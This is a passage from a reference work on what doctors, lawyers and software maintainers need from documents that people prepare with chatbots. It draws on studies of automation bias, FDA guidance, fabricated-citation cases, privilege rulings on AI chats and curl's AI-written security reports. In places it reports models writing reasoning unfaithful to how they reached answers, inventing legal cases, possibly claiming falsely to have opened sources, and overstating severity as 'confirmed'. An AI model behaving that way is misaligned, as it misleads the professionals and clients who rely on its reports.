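Many of g-AMIE's drafts left little room for improvement, so the first figure is not clear evidence of automation bias, where reviewers approve whatever the AI wrote. g-AMIE's first choice was correct in 81.7% of cases, and its full list included the right diagnosis in 91.7%. Early-career doctors' first choice was correct in only 53.3% of cases, yet editing failed to improve 80% of their drafts. For nurse practitioners and physician assistants, the figures were 63.3% and 83.3%. Reviewers therefore seldom improved anyone's diagnoses, and the difference in how often they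 improved AI and human drafts is partly due to the drafts' quality.

Automation bias can't explain the 13 cases that got worse, because a doctor who simply accepts a draft doesn't change it. Some reviewers may have overruled a correct diagnosis. Others may have removed material that the independent raters valued, such as the justifications that reviewers often deleted to shorten the notes. Vedadi and colleagues also doubt whether the ratings are reliable, because a reviewer writing for the patient or the billing office may have had different priorities from a rater judging medical quality.

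The reviewers could read the transcript but could not question or examine the patient, and in interviews they said they wanted to be able to contact the patient directly. A doctor with the patient in the room is much more likely to notice that a diagnosis is wrong. The g-AMIE result is therefore a reason not to rely on a doctor's sign-off as a safety check when the doctor has only the AI's text.

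### When is checking cheaper than redoing the work?

Developers often add an explanation hoping it will help the expert catch mistakes. Two papers from 2023 suggested why this often fails. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of catching an error. Fok and Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. On this account, an explanation helps when reading it and checking the answer takes less effort than working out the answer from scratch.

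Suppose a patient who takes nine medicines feels dizzy, and the doctor would need three minutes to review all nine. The times in this example are invented, except for the reading speed, which is again 240 words a minute.

| The document gives | Reading | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0 s | 180 s | 180 s |
| 200 words on how medicines can cause dizziness | 50 s | 180 s | 230 s |
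| The names and doses of two medicines that both lower blood pressure | 5 s | 20 s | 25 s |

The long explanation may be accurate, but it takes 50 seconds of the doctor's time and does not make the answer easier to check. A busy doctor might reasonably skip the check and trust the answer because the explanation sounds competent. With the two names, the doctor can look up the doses and measure the patient's blood pressure.

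The review in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* is consistent with this account. It reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify independently. It also reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Easy checks cover only what the document mentions. The doctor may confirm that both medicines lower blood pressure and never consider that the patient could be bleeding internally. A short justification can thus protect against errors of commission without reducing errors of omission, and it can even make errors of omission more likely.

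### Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) directly compared ways of presenting a conclusion. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The other three received GPT-4's output, with its mistakes left in, as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

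| Format | Average length | Model's diagnosis correct | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 209 words | 65% for first choice, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% for first choice |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

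The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was itself correct. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw the model's reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation, which gives little reason to think that the steps themselves exposed mistakes. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helped radiologists to recognise and correct the model's errors, and it may have done so compared with the ranked list.

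Part of the benefit came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more diagnosis right out of 20 when asked to reason step by step than when asked for a diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage. They still found a benefit from the reasoning when they used a statistical model that accounted for whether the AI was right. But they found no significant benefit when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. As they point out, this comparison leaves out the cases in which AI support made the most difference.

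The correctness of the explanation also had little effect on whether radiologists followed the advice. When the diagnosis was right and came with step-by-step reasoning, they followed it in 90.8% of cases if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% if it was flawed. They may have compared the diagnosis with the scan and paid less attention to the reasoning. That would be a sensible way to check, but it requires the scan, and a family doctor who gets only a patient's printout has nothing comparable to check it against.

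The ranked list did badly, although it was about as long as the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. Also, in three of the seven cases where the model's first choice was wrong, the right answer was lower on the list, and the radiologists still had to pick it out. The size of the effect is uncertain because these figures rest on only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

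The result does not show that every list is harmful. PreA's list had at most three diagnoses and included the evidence against each, and Everett and colleagues' system also showed conflicting evidence. Neither trial compared its list with another format. Still, a handover document should probably list two or three explanations, not five, with a clear note that there may be others.

### A reasoning trace is not a justification

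The 189 words the radiologists read were closer to a short justification than to a full reasoning trace. A current model may write thousands of words on a hard problem, including false starts, repeated checks and ideas it later drops. A doctor could mistake a dropped idea for a finding, or miss the sentence that matters. At 240 words a minute, even the radiologists' 189 words would take 47 seconds to read, about three times as long as PreA's doctors spent on a whole report.

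A justification is a separate text written so that the reader can check the answer. For the man with the cough, it might be "The cough began about ten weeks after his first dose of ramipril." The doctor can check both dates with the patient. The sentence is useful if it is true and relevant, whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer.

Faithfulness matters when the doctor wants to know why the model chose one diagnosis over another. Suppose the model changes its diagnosis from asthma to heart failure because the patient insists that the earlier answer was wrong. The new reasoning may mention only ankle swelling and breathlessness at night, real symptoms that support heart failure. A doctor could confirm every step and still not learn that the patient's objection caused the change.

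Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by adding a hint to the question, then checking whether the hint changes the answer and whether the reasoning mentions it. Models sometimes follow the hint without mentioning it. Spitzer and colleagues cite research that found explanations unfaithful to the model's decision, and they conclude that such explanations are of little help in verifying how the model reasoned. How often explanations are unfaithful depends on the model and the question, so a doctor cannot assume that any particular explanation is faithful or unfaithful.

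It is better to have software record the important influences, such as a change of diagnosis after the patient disagreed, than to rely on the model to report them.

### The FDA's test of independent review

US law contains a version of the same idea. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports medical decisions from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation. The software must also support or make recommendations to a health professional, work with medical information about a patient or from sources such as guidelines, and not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.

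The FDA's current guidance, reissued on 29 January 2026, explains how developers can meet the fourth criterion. They should describe in plain language how the software works, which data it relies on and how well it performed in testing. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. The FDA also recommends putting the information that matters most to the decision first, with further detail available, to avoid overloading the reader. A first page that lists the questions nobody has asked, with the full history after them, follows much of this advice.

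According to the guidance, software for urgent decisions fails the test because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), explains that the agency used to consider urgency under the third criterion and now does so under the fourth. The FDA argues that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly, citing a single conference paper from 2004. The argument is plausible, but it would also apply to many routine appointments, because a specialist who spends 15 seconds on a report before a three-minute consultation also has little time for independent review.

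Software aimed at patients does not qualify for the exemption. The guidance states that software that supports or makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. A chatbot that advises a patient about treatment would still meet that definition if it also produced a page that a doctor could check. The FDA would not necessarily have to approve every such chatbot, because it says it will apply its existing policies to software for patients, including its policy on low-risk wellness products. The fourth criterion is therefore more useful as a design standard for a consumer chatbot's handover document than as a route to exemption.

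The third criterion is a less reliable guide to design. The FDA accepts a ranked list of options as support for a professional's judgement, but a single specific diagnosis generally fails the criterion. The agency does not intend to enforce this when only one option is clinically appropriate. But in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when it came as a ranked list. A list legally leaves the choice to the doctor, who may still just take the first item.

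### Four ways to write the second page

The example first page for the man with the cough gives no diagnosis. It leaves possible explanations for the next page, which could take several forms.

| Format | What the doctor would read |
|---|---|
| Full trace | Several pages in which the model considers infection, asthma, acid reflux, ramipril and lung disease, and returns to some of them more than once |
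| Evidence for and against | "Ramipril. For: dry cough, began about ten weeks after the first dose. Against: does not explain the loss of 4 kg." The same for one or two other conditions |
| Decisive facts only | "Ramipril can cause a dry cough but would not explain the weight loss. Nobody has asked about smoking or a recent chest X-ray." |
| No conclusion | The history, medicines and measurements, with no suggested causes |

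The full reasoning trace is the weakest choice for a doctor with a patient waiting. It takes the longest to read, it may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion, and no trial described here tested one. It could still help a developer or hospital investigating a mistake, so the software can store it without printing it.

Leaving out the conclusion removes the risk that the doctor will anchor on it. But the doctor also loses a conclusion that may be better than their own, as it often was in Everett and colleagues' trial. Many doctors in the PreA study valued the suggested diagnoses, and doctors who want them may ask another chatbot that has less information about the patient.

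The decisive facts are the quickest to check and suit a doctor who already knows the common causes of a cough. But they depend heavily on the model's judgement about which facts are decisive. If it settles too early on ramipril as the cause, it may leave out the night sweats that point to an infection. Evidence for and against takes longer to read, but it gives the model a specific place to record what doesn't fit. A developer can also test the "against" entries, for example by giving the model cases with a known contradictory finding and counting how often it reports that finding.

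On present evidence, the best arrangement is probably to leave diagnoses off the first page and list two or three on the second, each with a line of evidence for and a line against. Doctors can then form a first impression from the facts and compare it with the AI's, as the second group did in Everett and colleagues' trial. Doctors short of time can turn straight to the second page. The trials don't show that this order catches more errors, but it adds little work and lets doctors decide which page to read first.

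Emergencies should be handled differently. If a patient reports sudden weakness on one side of the face, which could mean a stroke, the chatbot should immediately tell them to call an ambulance instead of preparing a document for an appointment. Any document it does write should put the weakness, the time it began and the possibility of a stroke at the top.

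## What does a lawyer need from a client who has used AI?

At a first meeting with a new client, called intake, a lawyer has to work out whether to take the case and how soon someone must act. The lawyer needs to know who the parties are, where the dispute arose, which deadlines apply, what happened and when, which documents the client has, and what outcome the client wants. A client who has used a chatbot may bring a finished letter or a legal strategy instead of these facts.

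A lawyer needs the names of the parties first, to check for conflicts of interest. A firm that represents a company usually can't also represent someone who wants to sue it. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer who has read damaging confidential information from a would-be client may have to turn down the other side's case, even if the would-be client never hires the lawyer. A handover document for a lawyer should therefore come in two parts. The first gives only the names and the kind of dispute, and the client sends the rest once the firm has checked for conflicts.

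### What a confident letter leaves out

Suppose a sales manager loses her job after complaining about discrimination, and a chatbot writes a letter to the employer demanding compensation.

| What intake must establish | Wording in the letter | What the lawyer still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Parties and conflicts | "The Company" | Which legal entity employed her? Does the firm already represent it? |
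| Jurisdiction | "Under applicable law" | Which state did she work in? Does her contract require arbitration? |
| Deadlines | "Respond within 14 days" | On what date did she learn of the dismissal? |
| Dated account | "A sustained pattern of retaliation" | What happened on which day, and who saw it? |
| Documents | "Extensive written evidence" | Which emails does she have? Has she signed anything since? |
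| Outcome | "$250,000 in damages" | Would she rather have her job back, or a good reference? |

The chatbot chose the employer's 14-day deadline. The client has her own deadline, because most federal discrimination claims in the United States require the employee to file a charge with a government agency first. The usual limit is 180 days, or 300 in states with an agency that enforces a similar law. If she lost her job seven months ago, she may be too late in one state and in time in another, but the letter includes neither her state nor the date she lost her job.

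A demand letter presents one side's case, so it leaves out facts that weaken it. The lawyer needs to hear those facts early, such as warnings about the client's work or a severance agreement in which she gave up the right to sue. The lawyer also needs to know whether she has already sent the letter, because the employer's lawyers can quote it against her.

An unfinished draft can be more useful to a lawyer than a polished one because its gaps are visible. *Transcript of judgment re contempt M00DD215* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026) quotes a sentence from an English appeal document about an unsigned lease. The sentence cites an evidence bundle at "pp [ref]". AI may or may not have written it, but nobody filled in the page number. That placeholder is embarrassing in a court filing, but in a client's draft it would show the lawyer what is missing.

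### How well can AI conduct intake?

Evidence from law is scarce. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate legal AI, describes testimony given at a hearing by the general counsel of a legal services organisation. He listed seven questions for the field to answer, including how well generative AI can communicate with clients and conduct intake. He drew on data from medicine because comparative legal studies were lacking.

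The medical results suggest that an AI intake tool would miss a lot, since people who describe symptoms to a chatbot often leave out relevant facts. Legal clients may leave out even more, because most people know that a doctor will want to hear about a fever, but far fewer know that a lawyer will want the date on a letter.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that current benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether legal AI is ready for people without lawyers, because it will perform very differently when a lawyer does not supply the input. It cites 2023 research in which typing and grammatical errors alone reduced models' performance by roughly 20% to 33%. Current models probably cope better with typos. A missing date is a more lasting problem, because a model cannot know when an employer dismissed someone unless the person tells it.

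*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reports an experiment on a related task, matching facts to the right law. Participants used AI help to report illegal online content under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and had to choose the legal provision that applied. Some received "evaluative" help, which sets out evidence for and against the options, while others received a conventional explanation of the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, the group with evaluative help chose the correct provision 28 percentage points more often.

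That figure covers only the cases in which the AI was wrong, so the format could still have a drawback when the AI is right. But it supports treating legal theories like possible diagnoses. The sales manager's document could list retaliation and breach of contract, each with a fact for and a fact against, instead of telling her she has a strong claim.

### Forty-five citations from a client

The best-documented case of a lawyer passing on a client's AI research is Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank. The High Court in London decided it together with *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, and Sharp (2025) gives the court's judgment on both.

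Hamad Al-Haroun claimed £89.4 million for alleged breaches of a financing agreement. The bank and a second defendant disputed the court's jurisdiction and asked it to reject the claim without a trial. In April 2025 the judge, Mrs Justice Dias, gave the defendants more time to file evidence. Al-Haroun applied to overturn that order, supporting his application with witness statements from himself and his solicitor, Abid Hussain of Primus Solicitors.

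A judicial assistant checked the 45 citations the two men had put before the court and found that 18 were to cases that did not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the quotations attributed to them, did not support the point they were cited for or had nothing to do with the application. One of the invented decisions was attributed to Dias herself. She dismissed the application on 9 May and referred the matter to the judges who enforce lawyers' duties to the court.

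Al-Haroun said he had produced the citations with public AI tools, legal search engines and online sources, and had been completely confident they were genuine. Hussain admitted that he had relied on his client's research without verifying it. A barrister had also received the documents and advised against the application but, according to Hussain's side, did not point out any fake citations.

The court found it "extraordinary" that the lawyer had relied on the client for accurate legal research, rather than the other way around. It held that lawyers may not rely on a lay client for the accuracy of citations or quotations in court documents. Lawyers must check AI research, including research somebody else did with AI, against authoritative sources, such as the official databases of legislation and judgments, before they use it in court or to advise a client. The judges accepted that Hussain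 had not known the citations were false, so they did not start contempt proceedings, but they referred him to the solicitors' regulator.

In United States v. Cohen (2024), Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's disbarred former lawyer, used Google's chatbot Bard to look for cases supporting an early end to his supervision by the court. He passed on three that did not exist, and his lawyer, David Schwartz, put them in a motion without checking them, believing that another lawyer had found them. The judge found no bad faith and imposed no sanctions. A note that the cases came from Bard might have prompted Schwartz to look them up.

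### What should accompany each authority?

Lawyers call the cases and statutes that support an argument authorities. The errors that the High Court described need different checks.

| Error | Example from the judgment | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 18 of the 45 citations in Al-Haroun | A link to an official database |
| The citation number belongs to another case | In Ayinde, a supposed housing case had the number of a case about business rates | Opening the link and comparing the names |
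| The quotation is not in the case | Several real cases in Al-Haroun | Searching the judgment for the quoted words |
| The law is weaker than the claim | In Ayinde, a council that "may" provide housing became one that must | The exact wording beside the claim |
| The case is real but does not help | All the cases cited in Zzaman, a tax appeal by a man who used AI and had no lawyer | Reading the cited paragraph |

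The barrister responsible for the Ayinde errors denied using AI, but a chatbot can make the same errors. Requiring a working link for each case would have exposed the 18 cases in Al-Haroun that did not exist. In Ayinde, a link built from the citation number would have opened a genuine judgment, so the error would have been found only if someone noticed that the judgment was about a charity's tax bill.

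Each authority in a handover document therefore needs a link to an official source, a quoted passage with its paragraph or section number, and a statement of whether the AI opened the source. The software should take that statement from its log, because a model that makes up a case can also falsely state that it opened the source. An entry might read: "Housing Act 1996, section 188(3): 'the authority may secure that accommodation is available'. Opened in the official legislation database on 2 December 2026. Client has not read it."

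These details make checking faster but do not replace it. The tribunal in Zzaman suggested asking an AI tool to provide specific paragraphs, not to answer when unsure, and to identify the weaknesses of one's case. Sharp doubted that the last two would materially reduce the risk and called checking against an authoritative source the critical safeguard.

Checking citations also costs the client money. At five minutes each, 45 citations would take a lawyer nearly four hours. In a later decision reproduced by Derecho Artificial, the UK's Upper Tribunal complained that such work also takes judges away from other judicial business. A document for a lawyer should therefore contain very few authorities, and often none, because the lawyer can find the law. It should focus on the dates and the emails, which only the client can supply.

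### Can the other side read it?

In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process American lawyers call discovery. Two doctrines limit what a client has to hand over. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about getting or giving legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material that someone prepares for litigation, so that opponents can't simply take each other's preparation.

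The Texas Lawbook points out that when someone has used AI, courts have to decide whether the material qualifies for work-product protection, and then whether the person waived, or gave up, that protection by sharing the material with an AI company.

The best-known ruling concerns documents much like those this reference covers. Federal prosecutors in New York charged Bradley Heppner, a finance executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on what he might argue in his defence. His lawyers had not asked him to. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. His lawyers argued that he had made the documents to talk to counsel, had included information from counsel and had later shared them with counsel.

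Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected the claim that Heppner's conversations with Claude were protected by attorney-client privilege. Claude is not a lawyer, and that alone defeated the claim. The conversations were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' text and disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff found the purpose of the conversations a closer question, but since Heppner had acted on his own, it mattered only whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, not whether he planned to show the results to his lawyers.

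Heppner's documents did not become privileged when he later sent them to his lawyers. Rakoff added that Heppner had waived any privilege in the information he typed in by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. A client who pastes a lawyer's email into a chatbot to have it explained could lose the email's privilege in the same way.

Rakoff rejected the work product claim because he read the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers had not prepared or requested the documents, and they conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy at the time. Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it "might arguably" have counted as a lawyer's agent. Privilege can cover the work of such an agent.

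### The Michigan ruling

Rakoff announced his decision in court on 10 February 2026. On the same day, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make Sohyon Warner hand over her ChatGPT material. Warner was suing Gilbarco for employment discrimination and represented herself after her lawyers had withdrawn. The defendants wanted all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the case.

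Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, refused the defendants' request mainly because they filed it 18 days after the discovery deadline. He added that it would have failed even if it had been on time. People who represent themselves can claim work product protection, and they waive it only by disclosing material to an opponent or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. Sharing material with ChatGPT did neither, because AI programs are "tools, not persons". Since this reasoning was an alternative ground, another court might give it less weight.

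The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The federal rule for civil cases protects documents that a party prepares for litigation, even without a lawyer. Heppner's case was criminal, and Rakoff followed appeals court decisions that tie that protection to lawyers' work. Warner was also acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers but acted without them.

### What have courts decided since?

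Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counts at least eight opinions in roughly four months, starting with Heppner. None binds other courts, and no appeal court had reviewed any of them when the law firm wrote the survey. A jury convicted Heppner on 7 May, according to Kiowa County Press' *Does Claude dream electric gavels?*, so an appeal could bring the question of whether AI chats are discoverable before a higher court.

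| Case | Who used the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heppner (New York) | Defendant with lawyers, acting on his own | No protection |
| Shealy (Massachusetts) | Client with a lawyer, through a non-lawyer and without the lawyer's direction | No protection |
| Warner (Michigan) | Plaintiff representing herself | Protection |
| Morgan v. V2X | Plaintiff representing himself | Protection, but he had to name the AI tool that received confidential files |
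| Tate v. Legacy (Texas) | A company's non-lawyer representative | Protection for most of the chats |
| Assini v. Hayward | Defendant representing himself | Court blocked a demand to OpenAI for his account material |

Baker Donelson draws the line between people who act as their own advocates and clients who have a lawyer but use AI independently. The Massachusetts decision fits this well because the court distinguished the earlier rulings on self-represented people on the ground that Shealy had a lawyer, as Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney* explains. Tate fits less well because it involved a company's representative, not a person acting as their own lawyer. The court there applied Texas's broad work-product rule and, as Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports, rejected the argument that a non-lawyer who shares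 information with ChatGPT necessarily waives protection.

Clients who already have a lawyer to hand a document to may therefore have the least protection when they write it with a chatbot on their own. People who have not yet hired a lawyer are in an uncertain position between the two groups. The Texas Lawbook gives the hypothetical example of a business owner who, after an accident, uses AI to write an account of the facts for a meeting with a lawyer the next morning. Six months later, the opponent demands every document made with a language model, and the account becomes a key part of their case.

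Expert witnesses have little protection against disclosure of their AI prompts. Baker Donelson describes a case against Shell in which the court ordered the production of an expert's prompts, because an opponent may examine how an expert reached a conclusion. If a doctor or engineer asks a chatbot about a client's papers and later testifies, those prompts could have to be disclosed too.

### Deciding what to put in the chat

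A full transcript would help the sales manager's lawyer by showing what she first remembered, in her own words, and which phrases came from the AI. It could help her employer for the same reason. In Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, the lawyer Schwanda Rountree warns that disclosing a plaintiff's first views of a claim, which may differ from the court papers, could be damaging. If the manager first typed that she probably lost her job for missing sales targets, the employer could use that statement against her.

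Keeping the transcript from her own lawyer would not solve this, because on Rakoff's reasoning the conversation lacked privilege from the moment she typed it. Passing it to a lawyer doesn't change that, and her lawyer needs to know what the other side might find. Deleting the conversation could be worse. People who expect a lawsuit generally have a duty to keep relevant records, so a chatbot should never suggest clearing the history.

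The client has more control over what goes into the chat. Before asking for the story, a chatbot could ask whether the user has a lawyer or plans to hire one, and warn that an opponent may be able to obtain the conversation. It could then offer a blank list of intake questions for the client to answer in a separate file and send only to the lawyer. This resembles the symptom tracker that the American Medical Association suggests for patients. Rakoff distinguished Heppner's documents from confidential notes that a client makes for a lawyer, because Heppner had shared the contents with Claude first. With a blank form, however, the client doesn't get follow-up questions.

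The lawyer could also direct the client to use a particular AI tool whose provider promises not to train on or disclose the text. Under Rakoff's reasoning, this might preserve privilege, but he did not decide the point. Printing "prepared for my lawyer" at the top of the output would probably not help, since Heppner's lawyers made much the same argument and lost.

If the client uses a consumer chatbot to write the document, the document should contain only names, dates, events and a list of papers. The employer's lawyers can question her about the facts anyway, so disclosing a plain timeline usually harms her case less than disclosing her doubts about it. She should tell her lawyer directly about the weak points and the lowest settlement she would accept.

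A record of which files the AI received is worth including even though an opponent may see it, because a court may demand one. In Tate, the party had to identify every document obtained through discovery that it had shared with ChatGPT. The record also has to cover files the AI could access without an upload. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes the case of Alan Tillman, who was defending himself against a trademark claim by Airbnb. A court order required him to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting the company's confidential files to an AI tool. He kept the files on his own hard drive and gave OpenAI's Codex program access to the folder. He told Airbnb's lawyers that nothing had been uploaded, but the court said that giving Codex access counted as submitting the files.

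On 2 December 2026 the court held that giving the program access to the files counted as submitting them. It barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay the company's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion. By his account, a list of uploads would have been empty, even though the program could open every confidential file in the folder. The handover document should therefore list the folders an AI agent could reach as well as the files it opened.

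## What does engineering review show about evidence the recipient can test?

A software maintainer, unlike a lawyer checking a citation, can often test a claim by running a program. The best-documented example is curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Anyone can report a security flaw to its small team.

In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, wrote that about 20% of the security reports curl received in the first half of 2025 were "AI slop", or worthless AI-written text. Only about 5% of all reports identified a genuine vulnerability. Many senders seemed to sincerely believe they were helping. They were like patients who bring a doctor a confident diagnosis, except that the maintainers usually knew nothing about the senders.

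Each report took three or four people perhaps half an hour each, and sometimes up to three hours each, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. One report in twenty was genuine, so even at 1.5 hours per report, the team spent about 30 hours on reports for every real vulnerability. Some members may have had only three hours a week for curl.

LWN, a news site about free software, reports from a talk by Stenberg that he added a form on which people had to declare whether they had used AI. After three or four reports, people stopped admitting it. Banning them did little because they could open a new account the next day. The team then removed the financial incentive by ending curl's reward programme on 31 January 2026. The programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019.

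### Why did the reports get better?

Within weeks, the problem had changed. In April 2026, Stenberg said the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to its level before the AI reports. In *The pressure*, from May, he wrote that reports were arriving at more than one a day.

| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
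| Spring 2026 | More than one a day | 15% to 16% |

Reports of genuine vulnerabilities arrived about once every ten weeks at the 2025 rate, and about once a week by spring 2026. Stenberg's weekly email of 11 April 2026 describes a typical week, with seven new reports and one confirmed. In *ignore the slop*, he wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent.

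Ending the rewards may have discouraged some of the worst reports, but it hardly explains why so many more good ones arrived. Better AI tools are the more likely cause. When Stenberg informally asked other projects, people from Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and many others said they saw the same trend. But some of the new reports came from professional security researchers and companies with their own AI scanners, so the improvement doesn't show that someone who can't read code can now get a reliable report from a chatbot.

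Better reports also brought more work. For each confirmed flaw, the team has to assess its importance, find out which versions it affects, write a fix and publish an explanation. The maintainers were so tired that they refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced 22 security fixes for a single release that October. A doctor whose patients all brought accurate summaries might likewise save time on each history but have more real problems to deal with.

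### What does curl ask reporters for?

curl's current policy tells people to explain the problem briefly in their own words and not to paste in long AI-written explanations. It offers no rewards. Serious flaws go to the team privately, while reporters should post those of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. The team also lists what it doesn't count as a vulnerability, such as a small memory leak, or a fault that appears only when someone uses curl in a way the documentation warns against.

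*Do excellent vulnerability reports*, a guide on Stenberg's blog, recommends that a person write the first paragraph, explaining in a few sentences what is wrong and what harm it can do. Anyone who can't write that paragraph does not yet understand the flaw well enough to report it. The report should also name the software version, include a reproducer (a script or small program that triggers the fault), and suggest a fix if possible.

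According to the guide, if a reporter leaves out the reproducer, the team has to write one, because it needs one to test the fix. A reproducer is useful even if the explanation around it is poor. To judge a paragraph about a flaw, a maintainer has to find the relevant code, follow the argument and decide whether the described sequence of events can occur. Running a reproducer script shows whether something goes wrong, however confident the prose sounds. The maintainer can then change one input at a time to see when the fault stops.

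A researcher at Anthropic reported the most serious curl flaw of 2026 on 15 September, with a package containing everything the team needed to reproduce it. The team confirmed the flaw within hours, though the researcher's skill and the flaw's obvious danger may also have helped speed this up. Stenberg notes that reproducers were once a difficult part of the job and that AI tools have made them much easier to produce.

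### One report written in two ways

Suppose someone uses an invented program called Photosort, which renames photographs by their titles, and loses a picture. They describe what happened to a chatbot and ask it to write to the program's maintainer. The first version of the report reads:

"Photosort's renaming module has a critical vulnerability. It does not adequately validate image metadata, so an attacker can trigger file operations that permanently destroy user data. An immediate fix is strongly recommended."

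Parts of this may be true, but the maintainer has to guess which metadata and which operations it refers to. The user can't check it either, because they don't know what the renaming module does. The second version gives the maintainer something to try.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Summary | Renaming two photos with the same title deletes one of them. |
| Version | Photosort 2.4.1 on Windows 11. No other version tried. |
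| Steps | Put two photos titled "Beach" in an empty folder. Choose "Rename by title". |
| Expected result | Two files. The manual says the program adds a number to repeated titles. |
| Observed result | One file, Beach.jpg. The user saw this in five attempts out of five. |
| Not known | Whether another person could cause this deliberately. |

The chatbot can add a minimal test, a short program that repeats the steps automatically:

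```
def test_keeps_both_photos(folder):
    make_photo(folder / "a.jpg", title="Beach")
    make_photo(folder / "b.jpg", title="Beach")
    rename_by_title(folder)
    assert count_photos(folder) == 2
```

The test creates two photos with the same title, runs the renaming function and checks that two photos remain. It fails in version 2.4.1 because only one is left. It should pass after a correct fix, and the maintainer can keep the test to catch the fault if it returns.

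A layperson can verify the second version before sending it, without understanding the code, by following the steps by hand and seeing whether a photo disappears. The document should still say who did what, for example "The user followed the steps by hand. AI wrote the test, and nobody has run it yet."

An AI-written test itself needs checking, because it may pass whether or not the program works. The maintainer can catch this by first running it on the faulty version, where a useful test has to fail. The test may also fail for an irrelevant reason, such as a missing file, so the maintainer should read the error message as well as the result. Since a stranger's code could be malicious, it is safest to run the test on an isolated machine.

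A test that expects the wrong result is a harder mistake to catch. In November 2026, an AI reported a vulnerability in curl but had the correct behaviour backwards, and its suggested repair would have introduced that vulnerability. A test based on the same misunderstanding would have failed on the original code and passed after the suggested repair. The Photosort report cites the manual for its expected result to guard against this mistake.

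### The test works but the severity is wrong

That finding was one of 45 in a single email from an Anthropic service that scans free software for security flaws. The service reported all 45 as vulnerabilities, with reproducers. Stenberg reports the team's initial verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug, with no security risk worth the name | 36 |
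| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The AI found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but it was right to call the problem a vulnerability in only five (11%). The team also lowered the severity of one finding from the AI's rating of medium to low. Curl's maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as even a low-severity vulnerability, which explains part of the gap. Some of the other 36 problems might have qualified under the older standard.

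A scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model in May had a similar result. The AI's report listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed", which meant only that the AI had checked its own work. After several hours of work, the curl team agreed with one, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three because curl's documentation already described the behaviour.

A reproducer shows that a problem can happen, but its severity depends on how likely it is to affect real users, who could cause it and what harm would follow. Many AI reports about curl involve sequences of options that nobody is likely to use. Experts can also change their minds about severity. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 18 April 2026 that he had confirmed a vulnerability and then decided it was just a bug.

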